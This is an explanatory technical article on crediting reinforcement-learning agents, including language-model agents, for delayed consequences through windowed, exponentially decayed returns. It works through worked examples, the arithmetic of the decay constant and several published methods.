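# Sliding-window returns with exponential decay: crediting an agent's actions for delayed consequences

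## Why delayed consequences are hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that rates how things are going, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Often an action affects the reward only several steps later, when the program has already done many other things. A common remedy scores each action by the rewards of the next few steps, giving later rewards less weight. This rule has no single inventor or standard name, but "windowed return" describes it. Delayed consequences have become a more pressing problem since developers began to train language models as agents, which browse the web, call tools and write code for dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether the task succeeded.

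### Agent, reward, policy

Suppose a person, the agent, looks after a houseplant for ninety days. The environment is the plant, its pot and the room. Each morning the agent looks at the plant and takes one of two actions, watering it or leaving it dry. The state is the condition of the whole environment at that moment, including the roots, which nobody can see. OpenAI's introductory *Key Concepts in RL* calls the visible part the observation, though much of the literature uses "state" for both. A step is one action and the environment's response, so here a step lasts a day. The ninety days make up an episode, also called a trajectory or a rollout.

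At each step the agent receives a reward, for example +1 for every new leaf and −1 for every leaf that turns yellow. The return is the sum of these rewards. Training adjusts the policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state, to make the expected return as high as possible. A policy usually assigns probabilities to actions ("if the soil is dry, water with probability 0.8"), so the agent sometimes tries the alternative.

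Policy-gradient methods adjust those probabilities directly. They give every action a score and make the action more likely in proportion to it, or less likely if the score is negative:

Δθ = α · Σₜ scoreₜ · ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable weights, and πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to action aₜ in state sₜ. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient ∇θ log πθ makes this action more probable. The learning rate α is a small number that limits the size of each change.

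A policy with a single weight θ might water with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 at a starting weight of θ = 0. The gradient of the log-probability of watering is then also 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, a score of 4 for watering raises θ to 0.2 and the probability of watering to about 0.55. A score of 8 would raise the probability to about 0.60, and a score of −4 would lower it to about 0.45. These updates are easy to compute once the scores exist, but it is hard to find a score that reflects what the action did.

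### The credit assignment problem

In 1961, Marvin Minsky asked how a learning system should divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) collect six later paraphrases in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and find that they all return to Minsky's question. In his doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton (1984) studied how to assign credit over time, as distinct from structural credit assignment, which concerns which of a network's internal parameters deserve the credit.

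Delayed reward poses at least three separate difficulties, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The agent overwaters on day 10, and a leaf turns yellow seven steps later, on day 17. Pignatelli and colleagues note that the number of possible histories that could connect an action to an outcome grows with the delay, often combinatorially. Sometimes the delay occurs because the action is useful only when later actions follow it. In the key-to-door task, a standard test, the agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door that the key opens, and picking up the key has no value if the agent's policy never takes it to the door.

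The agent takes many other actions between an action and its delayed consequence. From day 11 to day 17 it made seven more choices about water, and perhaps none of them had anything to do with the yellow leaf. Pignatelli and colleagues give a minimal case: a small maze in which the first move determines whether the episode ends in a reward, and every later move is as good as any other. A learner that goes by recency will reinforce the last moves most, even though only the first one mattered. Ignoring everything that happened in between doesn't work either, because in the key-to-door task the later actions do matter.

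Learning is harder when the reward is rare. If the leafy plant is replaced with an orchid and only a flower counts, most episodes end with a return of zero, so every score is zero and the formula changes nothing. A similar problem arises when the environment is so random that actions hardly influence what happens next. Rarity and delay are separate problems, since an action can have frequent effects that all arrive late, and a rare reward can immediately follow the action that caused it. Language-model agents commonly face both, because their only reward is often an outcome reward, a single number for success or failure at the end of the episode.

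A windowed return partly addresses the first two of these difficulties. It doesn't help with the third, because the return is still zero if the agent never receives a reward.

### Two extreme answers and a compromise

The simplest way to score an action is to use only the reward from its own step. These scores have little noise because each reflects the randomness of a single step. But suppose an agent is caring for a plant, and a heavy watering makes the plant grow one new leaf that day but lose two a week later. If the agent learns only from same-day rewards, it will water heavily every day. More training won't fix this, because the score for a watering never includes the leaves lost a week later.

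At the other extreme, every action receives the return of the whole episode, so none of its effects fall outside the score. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that the updates point the right way when averaged over enough episodes. That can take many episodes, because a single return is a noisy measure of how good each action was. The same reward may go "to many unrelated earlier actions" (Stanford notes, *Policy Gradients*).

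Suppose each day's reward varies randomly with a standard deviation of about one leaf, independently from day to day, and one particular watering adds exactly one leaf to the total. To measure that effect with a standard error of half a leaf, an experimenter comparing returns with and without the watering needs about eight episodes of each kind for every day the score covers. Measuring the effect of this single watering over the full ninety days therefore takes about 720 episodes with it and 720 without.

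Part of this noise can be removed without changing the average update. Watering on day 60 cannot have changed the leaves on day 20, so the score for day 60 needs only the rewards from that day onwards, a sum known as the reward-to-go. OpenAI's *Extra Material* proves that actions should get no reinforcement for past rewards. Those rewards are already fixed when the agent draws its action, and a fixed number times the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the actions the policy might draw. Leaving out past rewards helps less for early actions. The score for the first morning's action still includes all ninety days of luck, and if the only reward comes at the end of the episode, there are no past rewards to leave out.

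The windowed return is a compromise between the two extremes. It adds up the rewards from the action's own step and a fixed number of later steps, discounting the later ones by a constant factor per step, and leaves out the rest. In the plant example, a window covering the day of the action and the next seven days would include the yellow leaf. Even without this discount, the experimenter would need 64 episodes of each kind instead of 720.

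A designer who uses sliding-window returns with exponential decay assumes that effects come soon and that closeness in time is a fair proxy for causation. In the master's thesis *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, Schubert (2022) calls this assumption naive. Schubert argues that if every action in a sequence was strictly necessary for the result, all of them deserve equal credit, but a rule based on closeness gives the early ones less. The objection seems right in such cases. How much it matters depends on how long effects take in the task and how much noise the designer would have to accept to credit actions over a longer period.

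### Baseline, advantage and group normalisation

The raw size of the score can be misleading, whichever sum is used. Suppose the plant gains 12 leaves on average if the agent waters on a certain morning and 10 if it does not. Both numbers are positive, so the formula makes either action more likely whenever the agent takes it. Subtracting a baseline, the return expected before the action is chosen, removes the part common to both. With a baseline of 11, watering scores +1 and leaving the plant dry scores −1. In the one-weight policy above, with an even chance of watering, the raw returns change θ by +6 after a watering and by −5 after a dry morning (before applying the learning rate), an average of +0.5. With the baseline, the change is +0.5 in both cases, so the average is the same but no longer hidden by variation between the two actions. Any baseline that does not depend on the chosen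 action leaves the average unchanged, for the same reason that past rewards drop out.

The advantage is the return minus the baseline. Its exact form is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected return from s when the policy picks the action. OpenAI describes it as how much better an action is than one drawn at random from the policy, provided the agent follows the policy afterwards. An advantage therefore changes as the policy changes. Once the agent waters on nine such mornings in ten, V rises to 11.8 and the advantage of watering shrinks from 1 to 0.2, even though the plant has not changed. Nobody knows Q and V exactly outside toy examples, so training relies on estimates, which may come from a second, learned model.

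Group normalisation provides a baseline without a second model. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is the difference between its return and the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a training method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, works this way. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1, and six fail, with a reward of 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the group adds nothing to the update, so rare rewards remain a problem. Normalisation also doesn't identify which action within an attempt deserves the credit, because it compares only whole attempts.

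### Tokens, turns and episodes

What counts as one action by a language model is a matter of choice. It could be a token, which is a word or a piece of a word, or a turn, which is one whole message or tool call and may contain thousands of tokens. An episode is the whole task, from the first instruction to the final result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, treats the token as the action when a model writes a single answer and the turn as the action when a model works as an agent.

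Tokens and turns differ both in size and in how they lead to the next state. The state after a token is the text so far with that token added, while the state after a turn depends on what a tool returned or how a web page looked, and the agent sees only part of that state. Credit assignment for an agent is therefore a nested problem of finding which turn mattered, then which tokens within it.

Typical lengths have grown considerably. By Zhang's figures, a single answer runs from about 500 tokens for easy mathematics to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. Agents' episodes span from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens a turn. At that rate, an effect that appears ten turns after an action is ten steps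 away when steps are counted in turns, but about 20,000 when they are counted in tokens. Counting in turns therefore lets a fairly short window cover such delays.

Basic GRPO has no window and gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. Zhang considers this a crude approximation, but one that works when attempts are short. For an agent, it means that dozens of correct actions after one wrong tool call at turn 3 get the same penalty as the wrong call.

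## How the windowed, decayed sum is computed

Unlike basic GRPO, a windowed return gives each action a score of its own. For the action at step t and a window of length w, the score is

G(t) = Σ γᵏ · r(t+k), for k = 0, 1, …, w

Here r(t+k) is the reward that arrives k steps after the action at step t. (Some textbooks number an action's own reward t+1 instead of t.) The decay constant γ multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, and rewards after step t+w are excluded. With γ = 0.8 and w = 2, the score is r(t) + 0.8·r(t+1) + 0.64·r(t+2), so a window of length 2 covers three rewards. Cichosz used the same sum in *Truncating Temporal Differences* (1995), calling it the "m-step truncated return", with m = w + 1, and traced it to work by Watkins from 1989.

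Both extremes from the plant example are special cases of this sum. With w = 0, the sum includes only the same-day reward. With γ = 1 and a window that reaches the end of the episode, it equals the reward-to-go.

### The deleted backup

Suppose an agent works on a server for twelve steps. It deletes a backup at step 2, earns +1 for passing a test at step 4, and harmlessly reads a file at step 7. At step 8 the task requires a restore, regardless of what the agent has done before. The agent loses 10 because the backup is gone. At step 12 it earns +1 for passing a second test. Neither test depends on the backup.

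| Step | Event | Reward | γ = 0.8, w = 5 | γ = 0.8, w = 6 | γ = 1, w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | routine work | 0 | +0.51 | +0.51 | +1 |
| 2 | deletes the backup | 0 | **+0.64** | **−1.98** | **−9** |
| 3 | routine work | 0 | −2.48 | −2.48 | −9 |
| 4 | passes a test | +1 | −3.10 | −3.10 | −9 |
| 5 | routine work | 0 | −5.12 | −5.12 | −10 |
| 6 | routine work | 0 | −6.40 | −6.14 | −9 |
| 7 | reads a file | 0 | **−7.67** | **−7.67** | **−9** |
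| 8 | restore fails | −10 | −9.59 | −9.59 | −9 |
| 9 | routine work | 0 | +0.51 | +0.51 | +1 |
| 10 | routine work | 0 | +0.64 | +0.64 | +1 |
| 11 | routine work | 0 | +0.80 | +0.80 | +1 |
| 12 | passes a test | +1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1 |

A score based on causation would assign the whole loss to the deletion at step 2 and none of it to the harmless read at step 7. With γ = 0.8 and w = 5, however, the deletion's window closes at step 7, one step before the loss. The deletion scores +0.64, its discounted credit for the first test, while the read gets the second-worst score in the episode. The agent passes the first test whether or not it deletes the backup, so a good baseline would cancel the 0.64 on average. A window that is too short therefore leaves the agent indifferent to deleting backups, rather than eager to do it.

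Extending the window by one step adds the loss to the deletion's score with a weight of 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. The score falls to −1.98, which has the right sign. But it is the least negative of the seven scores that include the loss, and the read still gets almost four times as much blame.

Without decay (γ = 1), the deletion and the read both score −9. The routine work at step 5 gets the worst score, −10, because neither test falls inside its window. The scores from step 2 to step 8 therefore contain no information about which action caused the loss.

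Because the weights never rise with delay, no decay constant between 0 and 1 would make this loss count more against the deletion than against the read. Training can correct the blame placed on the read only over many episodes, including some in which the agent reads the file with the backup still in place.

### Computing the scores

A program that trains the agent while it acts can keep a buffer, a short list of the most recent steps. After every step it follows this procedure:

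1. Add the step's situation, action and reward to the buffer.
2. If the buffer now holds w + 1 steps, compute the windowed return of the oldest one, use it to score that action, and remove the step.
3. If the episode has ended, score the remaining steps too, counting every reward after the end as zero, and empty the buffer.

With w = 5, the buffer first fills at step 6, when the program can score step 1. The deletion gets its +0.64 right after step 7, just before the loss. Every score comes w steps after its action, and Cichosz saw this delay as a possible weakness of long windows, since learning lags behind experience. The delay makes no difference if training starts only after the episode ends, as in GRPO.

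The third instruction is easy to forget. After step 12 the program can score step 7 with a full window, which leaves steps 8 to 12 in the buffer with sums of five, four, three, two and one rewards. If the program stopped there, those five actions would never get a score. This would be especially harmful with an outcome reward at step 12, because six actions have that reward in their windows and only the earliest would receive any credit for it.

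Sums near the end of an episode include fewer rewards, so they can differ from earlier sums even when every reward is the same. If the agent earned +1 at every step, an action in the middle of the episode would score 3.69 and the last one only 1. A baseline that ignores how many steps are left would make the late actions look bad.

When the whole episode is available, there is a faster way. The program starts at the last step and works backwards:

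G(t) = r(t) + γ · G(t+1) − γʷ⁺¹ · r(t+w+1)

To score an action, the program multiplies the next action's score by γ, because those rewards are now one step further away, then adds the action's own reward and subtracts the decayed value of the one reward that has dropped out of the window. For the deletion, with w = 5, the next score is −2.48, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives −1.98. The deletion's own reward is zero. The loss at step 8 has dropped out of the window, and subtracting its decayed value of −2.62 gives −1.98 + 2.62 = 0.64. Before the subtraction, the sum covers seven rewards, so −1.98 is also the score for w = 6. The work per step does not depend on the window's length.

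Cichosz gives a version that runs forwards, for learning during the episode. For the windowed return it becomes

G(t+1) = [G(t) − r(t) + γʷ⁺¹ · r(t+w+1)] / γ

The two versions are mathematically equivalent, but Cichosz warns that rounding can cause problems in the forward one, which divides by γ at every step. With γ = 0.8, each division enlarges any earlier rounding error by a quarter, so an error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ after 100 steps and to more than 2,000 after 200. Working backwards shrinks earlier errors instead. For a window of six rewards, the simplest fix is to recompute the sum from the buffer at each step.

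### The same rule from the reward's side

The program can also start from the rewards. Whenever a reward arrives, the program adds it to the scores of the last w + 1 actions, multiplied by γ for each step back. With γ = 0.8 and w = 5, the loss at step 8 adds −10 to the score of step 8, −8 to step 7, −6.4 to step 6, −5.12 to step 5, −4.10 to step 4 and −3.28 to step 3. It adds nothing to step 2, which is outside the window. Adding the rewards from the two tests in the same way gives the scores in the table.

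In a policy-gradient method, the program doesn't even need to store the scores. Let g(t) stand for the gradient ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) from the update formula. The program keeps a fading sum of recent gradients,

z(t) = γ · z(t−1) + g(t) − γʷ⁺¹ · g(t−w−1)

and changes the weights by α · r(t) · z(t) whenever a reward arrives. This running sum is an eligibility trace with a cut-off. Ordinary eligibility traces have no last term, so old actions fade but never drop out. They also fade by γλ per step instead of γ, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, explains. The trace decay λ has a separate job only when a critic supplies value estimates. Without a critic, γλ acts as a single decay constant.

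The technique is older than the name "truncated return". Cichosz finds it in 1983 work by Barto, Sutton and Anderson and in Sutton's 1984 thesis, both inspired by Klopf.

Without a cut-off, a trace needs only one stored number per weight of the policy. With a cut-off, the program must also keep the last w + 1 gradients so that it can subtract them later, and each gradient is as large as the policy. For a language model with billions of weights, a buffer of actions and rewards takes much less memory.

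Cichosz also preferred buffers because they need less computation. When a learner stores its predictions in a table, a plain implementation of traces has to update every entry at every step. His simulated car-parking task had 1,260 entries, while his buffer held 25 steps. On a standard pole-balancing task, his 25-step version, which also used value estimates, did slightly better than the published results with full traces. The weights had shrunk to about 2% over 25 steps, so the cut-off discarded little.

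*Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020) contrasts forward-view methods, which must wait for future rewards, with backward-view methods, which can update during the episode. For windowed returns, the two give exactly the same total update if the policy's weights stay fixed until the episode ends. If the weights change during the episode, the trace contains gradients from slightly older policies, so the updates differ, but the difference is small when the learning rate is low.

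Either way, the program must reset the sum at the end of each episode, or it will credit the last actions of one episode with the first rewards of the next. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for doing such calculations on graphics processors, computes eligibility traces forwards in time and clears the running sum at end-of-episode markers.

### Credit is copied, not divided

Handing rewards back in this way does not split them up. The first action to receive a reward gets all of it, the next gets a fraction γ of it, and so on. Altogether the reward counts with a total weight of

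1 + γ + γ² + … + γʷ = (1 − γʷ⁺¹) / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.8 and w = 5, the total weight is 3.69, so a loss of 10 produces 36.9 points of blame. With w = 6 it produces 39.5. With γ = 1 the total weight is w + 1, so the same loss produces 70 points when w = 6. A reward near the start of an episode counts for less because fewer actions receive it. The +1 at step 4 reaches only four actions, with a total weight of 2.95. The first column of scores in the table sums to about −30.3, although the episode's rewards sum to −8.

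Copying a reward into several scores is correct because each score estimates what follows from one action, and two actions can both be necessary for the same result. Dividing all the scores by 3.69 would have the same effect as lowering the learning rate. However, lengthening the window or raising γ also makes the updates larger, so comparing two settings at the same learning rate partly compares the size of their updates, unless the training method rescales the scores.

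### Late effects and late reports

The deletion does no harm until the task needs the backup. In other cases the consequence is immediate and only the report is late, for example because a test suite takes three steps to run. A windowed return treats both cases alike, and it handles late reports badly. With γ = 0.8 and a lag of three steps, the action responsible gets a weight of 0.51, while the three actions after it, which did not contribute, get 0.64, 0.8 and 1.

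If the lag is known, the program can correct for it exactly by holding each action in a buffer for three steps, then pairing it with its reward at full weight. No decay is needed because it is clear which action earned the reward.

Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways of handling such a lag. In their test world, two agents cross a small grid through the only gap in a wall. Every step costs 1, and the episode ends with a reward of +10 when both stand on their targets. One agent had no delay, and the other had a delay of three steps. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of predicted returns for each action in each situation. When an agent's observations arrived late, the rewards arrived equally late, and the researchers tried three treatments:

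- *Truncated.* The program credited each reward to the observation and action at hand when it arrived. Rewards still on their way at the end of the episode were lost, including the +10 for reaching the targets. Learning suffered badly.
- *Flushed.* The program also processed the rewards left over at the end, but still paired them with the wrong actions. The agents now learned about the goal, along the same learning curve as agents whose actions take effect late and whose training ignores the lag.
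- *Aligned.* The program held each action until its own reward arrived and emptied the buffer at the end. This restored the performance the agents had reached with immediate rewards.

The truncated version both loses rewards and misplaces them, so its poor result alone wouldn't show how much harm the misplacement does. The flushed version separates these two faults. Alignment takes little memory, since the program only has to remember as many steps as the lag lasts.

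The same remedy works when the agent's commands take effect late. A naive program credits the command just issued with the result of one issued several steps earlier. Sintes and colleagues prove that holding each command in a buffer until it takes effect removes this mismatch for Q-learning. Methods that learn from the current policy's own choices still have a problem, because the buffer contains actions chosen by a slightly older policy. Sintes and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be negligible for small tables but serious for neural networks. Their analysis assumes a constant lag.

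If the lag varies, something else must link the report to its action, such as a test result that includes the number of the job that produced it. Neither method helps with the deletion, because the delay before the loss depends on when the task calls for a restore. Here that happened at step 8, six steps after the deletion, but in another episode the loss might have come after three steps or thirty.

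### Weights that do not decay exponentially

The buffer method doesn't require exponential weights, because the program can multiply the reward at each delay by any number the designer chooses. A flat window (the γ = 1 column in the table) gives every delay up to w the same weight. A window can also start after a dead time in which no effect is possible.

Suppose the designer knew that deleting something causes harm only after four or more steps, and gave a weight of 1 to delays of four to six steps and 0 to all others. The deletion would then score −10 and the harmless read +1. But steps 3 and 4 would also score −10, and the action that passed the first test would get no credit for it. A window with a dead time suits effects whose delays fall in a narrow range, but it misses effects with other delays. Even arbitrary weights need only w + 1 multiplications per action, so computing time is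 not a major obstacle.

A dead time suits human feedback because people need a moment to react. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, presented TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. In the Mountain Car task, where a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to climb out, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. Knox and Stone therefore assumed that each key press referred to one action, and weighted each recent action by the probability that it was the one. They ruled out reactions faster than 0.2 seconds and treated all delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely.

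If a key press comes exactly at the end of a 150-millisecond step, that step gets no credit. The step before it overlaps the permitted range for 0.1 seconds out of 0.4, so it gets 0.25. The two steps before that get 0.375 each. These weights add up to 1, so TAMER divides the credit among the steps, whereas a windowed return copies it to each step. TAMER also doesn't need to add up future feedback, because the trainer is supposed to have considered an action's long-term effects before pressing the key. The delay is the uncertain time the trainer takes to give that feedback.

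Nineteen people trained agents on Mountain Car. For the first five episodes, their agents did better on average than two versions of a standard learning algorithm, but then the better-tuned version caught up. Knox and Stone did not try other weightings on the same task, so the result supports learning from human feedback as a whole but doesn't show how much the dead time contributed.

### Two agent systems from 2026

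Decayed credit is also used outside language model training, in software that surrounds a model whose weights stay fixed. *PYTHALAB-MERA* (Iscan, 2026) describes such a system for writing code. The model gets up to three attempts at a program. Before each attempt, a small controller selects memories to add to the prompt, such as an earlier program that failed in a similar way. Automatic checks then turn the result into a reward between −1 and 1. A memory that didn't help immediately may still have led to a better second attempt, so the controller passes later rewards back to earlier choices.

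Each choice has an eligibility that starts at 1 and is multiplied by γλ with every further attempt. To weight a new reward for each choice, the controller multiplies the choice's eligibility by a constant and caps the result at 0.5. It skips any choice whose eligibility has fallen below a minimum, so the minimum sets where the window ends. Because there is no critic, γ and λ act as a single decay constant. The cap can make all the weights equal. For example, with a constant of 1 and γλ = 0.8, it reduces the weights over three attempts from 1, 0.8 and 0.64 to 0.5 each. An attempt's own reward can also count twice, once immediately with a weight of 1 and again when the controller distributes the delayed credit.

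On three hard tasks with three runs each, PYTHALAB-MERA passed the checks in eight of nine runs, while a version in which the model only revised its own work passed in none. These results are weak evidence of the credit rule's effect, because Iscan did not test the system without the rule, and the nine runs took only 14 attempts in total, so there were few delays for the rule to account for.

*KPHarness* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a simpler rule to an agent that plays Minecraft. When the agent gets stuck, the surrounding software tries a short test action or a recovery strategy, such as backing up and turning around. Each choice receives immediate credit for signs of progress. If the episode succeeds, each choice also receives a bonus of γᵈ, where γ = 0.8 and d is the choice's distance from the end, with no cut-off. The software ranks choices largely by their average credit,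 so a strategy doesn't gain an advantage merely from frequent use.

The size of the bonus depends heavily on the unit of distance. In a task to collect sand, the software chose to back up and turn at turn 23, then to find and centre the target again at turn 24. The agent finished at turn 29. If distance were counted in turns, the bonuses would have been about 0.26 and 0.33, but Chen and colleagues report 0.8 and 1.0. Those figures are consistent with counting distance in chosen strategies, which extends credit much further back in the game for the same decay constant.

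The full system completed 70 of 149 tasks, compared with 63 for a version that did not learn from the outcomes of its tests. That version lacked the whole learning mechanism, including the immediate credit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decayed bonus. Chen and colleagues call the bonus heuristic and note that it records an association with success, not what any single choice contributed.

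## What the decay constant does to weights and preferences

In the backup example, a decay constant of 0.8 shrank a loss six steps away to about a quarter of its size. That is hard to guess from 0.8 alone, and the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 is even harder to see. Converting γ into a number of steps makes both clearer.

### Half-life and effective horizon

The half-life is the delay d at which a reward's weight falls to one half. Solving γᵈ = 0.5 gives d = ln 0.5 / ln γ. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), the sum of all the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … without a window. An agent that earned +1 at every step forever would have this discounted return, the same as if the first 1/(1 − γ) steps counted in full and the rest were ignored.

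| γ | Half-life (steps) | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight after 10 steps | Weight after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0001 | almost 0 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 5 | 0.11 | almost 0 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

*Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) gives 1/(1 − γ) as a rule of thumb for an agent's time horizon, but later rewards still count. For γ close to 1, a reward that arrives exactly at this horizon has a weight of about 0.37, and about 37% of the total weight lies beyond it. A large enough loss can therefore affect an action's score from several horizons away, unless a window excludes it. With γ = 0.99 and a window of ten steps, all the weights lie between 0.90 and 1, so the window almost entirely determines the horizon.

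### Tokens, turns and seconds

These figures count steps, so the effect of γ depends on what the designer defines as a step. If a turn contains m tokens, a per-token constant of γ amounts to γᵐ per turn. At 0.99 per token, the weight falls to 0.0066 after a turn of 500 tokens and to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ after a turn of 2,000 tokens, roughly the average in the SWE-bench setup described earlier. To get 0.95 per turn with 500-token turns, the designer needs about 0.9999 per token.

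A per-token decay constant converts to a single per-turn constant only if all turns are equally long. At 0.999 per token, a 200-token turn multiplies the weight of later rewards by 0.82, and a 1,000-token turn multiplies it by 0.37. If turn lengths vary, the credit for an early action depends on how long the later turns are.

*Turn-PPO* (2025) compares two versions of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method with a critic. One version treats each token as an action, and the other treats each turn as an action. Both call the discount per step γ, so the same value of γ has very different effects in the two versions.

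Some newer methods use one decay constant for turns and another for tokens. *VAGEN* (2025) does this for agents that also process images. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets γ to 0.95 per turn and 1 per token on all four of its benchmarks. It computes an advantage for each turn, which fixes the average score of the whole message. It then shifts the token advantages so that they average zero within the message and only raise or lower the scores of individual tokens. A long message therefore doesn't increase the discount on earlier turns.

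When steps last different amounts of time, the designer can tie the discount to the clock on the wall:

γ = exp(−Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the duration of the step and τ is the time after which a weight has fallen to 1/e, or about 0.37. With τ set to one hour, a two-second file read has γ ≈ 0.9994 and a ten-minute test run has γ ≈ 0.85. *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (2022) instead writes the discount as e^(−τd) for an action of duration d, so its τ is a rate and a larger value means faster decay.

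γ also needs to change when a designer changes how often an agent acts. If γ is 0.8 for a robot that acts once a second, keeping the same discount per second at ten actions a second requires a γ of 0.8^0.1, or about 0.978. Keeping 0.8 would shorten the effective horizon from five seconds to half a second. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* also multiplies the reward by the step length, since otherwise ten times as many steps would bring ten times as much reward.

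Even then the match is imperfect. De Asis and Sutton (2024) point out in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* that a naive conversion leaves the discrete return misaligned with the continuous one. For instance, the formula above discounts rewards that arrive after a step but not those that arrive during it. If rewards arrive evenly over the ten-minute test run, their average weight should be 0.92, but the sum gives them a weight of 1. For a two-second step the difference is negligible.

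A designer may also prefer to discount per decision instead of per unit of time. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) describes both options for lifts, where decisions come at irregular intervals. With γ = 0.99 per simulated time step, a gap of 5 time steps between decisions leaves a weight of 0.95, and a gap of 60 leaves 0.55. With γ = 0.99 per decision, both gaps leave 0.99. Discounting per decision makes the horizon short in real time when the building is busy and long when it is quiet, which seems hard to justify if waiting time is what matters.

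### When the discount is part of the goal

A designer might set γ below 1 for either of two reasons. An early reward may be worth more than a late one, in which case the discount is part of the goal. Or the goal may be the undiscounted total, with γ there only to make the scores less noisy. The formula for the score is the same in both cases, so one can't tell from the code alone which reason the designer had.

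Discounting can also represent the chance that an episode ends at any step. If the episode continues after each step with probability γ, the agent reaches a reward d steps away with probability γᵈ, so the expected sum of undiscounted rewards before the episode stops equals the discounted return. At γ = 0.95, the episode has a 5% chance of stopping at each step and lasts 20 steps on average. If rewards are already discounted by γ, a stopping probability of p per step changes the discount to (1 − p)γ, as in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022). Adding a 5% chance of stopping to γ = 0.99 shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 17.

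This interpretation requires the risk of being cut off to be the same at every step. An agent with a fixed limit of 100 turns faces no risk at turn 10 and is certain to be cut off at turn 100, so no constant γ describes its situation.

Discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait n further steps for a reward of 2. Waiting is worth 2γⁿ, so it is better only if γ exceeds 2^(−1/n), which means the half-life must be longer than the wait. The threshold for γ is 0.5 for one step, 0.933 for ten steps and 0.993 for a hundred.

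The same arithmetic applies to harm. At γ = 0.8, a loss of 10 counts as 1.07 if it comes ten steps later and 0.86 if it comes eleven steps later. If deleting the backup had earned +1 immediately for freeing disk space, and the loss came eleven or more steps later, deleting it would be the best policy under the discounted goal, and more training would only make the agent choose it more reliably.

Under pure exponential decay, the preference between two future rewards stays the same as they come closer, because their weights grow by the same factor. Adding a window can reverse that preference. For example, with γ = 0.95 and w = 6, a reward of 1 four steps away is preferred to a reward of 2 eight steps away, because only the smaller reward is inside the window. Two steps later, with the rewards unchanged, the larger one has entered the window and is preferred by 1.47 to 0.90.

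Designers sometimes want the preference for speed. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to solve mathematics problems with less text. A correct answer earned γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens before it, and a wrong answer earned nothing. At γ = 0.9999, a correct answer would be worth 0.980 after 200 tokens and 0.951 after 500. They trained with GRPO, which scores whole attempts, so γ made short correct answers worth more than long ones without favouring late tokens over early ones.

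If γ is too low, a quick guess becomes the best policy. To put numbers on a small example from Ayoub and colleagues, suppose a hasty policy finishes in two steps and is right 90% of the time, while a careful policy is always right but takes three steps, or four in a fifth of cases. The hasty policy is worth 0.9γ and the careful one 0.8γ² + 0.2γ³, so the careful policy is better only if γ is above about 0.915. They prove that, for any finite set of policies, discounting with any γ close enough to 1 ranks the policies by accuracy and uses length only to break ties. The threshold depends on the problem, so they suggest lowering γ until training accuracy begins to fall.

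With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the average answer to grade-school problems shrank from 218 to 170 tokens while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On a harder set, answers shrank from 491 to 385 tokens and accuracy went from 64.8% to 64.6%. Accuracy held up partly because the results reported for each model were those with the shortest answers among the settings that had kept training accuracy. In a separate test with a smaller model, lower values of γ kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy. The discount also had to exclude the final answer. When it covered the entire response, accuracy on the grade-school problems fell by half a point to one point, because the model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

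### When the discount is only an estimation tool

Discounting can make an effect easier to detect even when the goal itself has no discount, as in the plant example. Detecting one extra leaf from undiscounted ninety-day returns took about 720 episodes of each kind. Suppose the leaf appears a week after an early watering. With γ = 0.95, the variance of the sum falls from 90 to about 10, while the weight of the extra leaf falls only to 0.70. About 170 episodes of each kind are then enough to detect the effect equally reliably.

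A lower γ isn't always better. At γ = 0.8, the noise is smaller still, but the leaf counts for only 0.21, and the number of episodes rises to about 500. At γ = 0.99, that number is about 390. The best value depends on how long the effect is delayed, which the designer often doesn't know.

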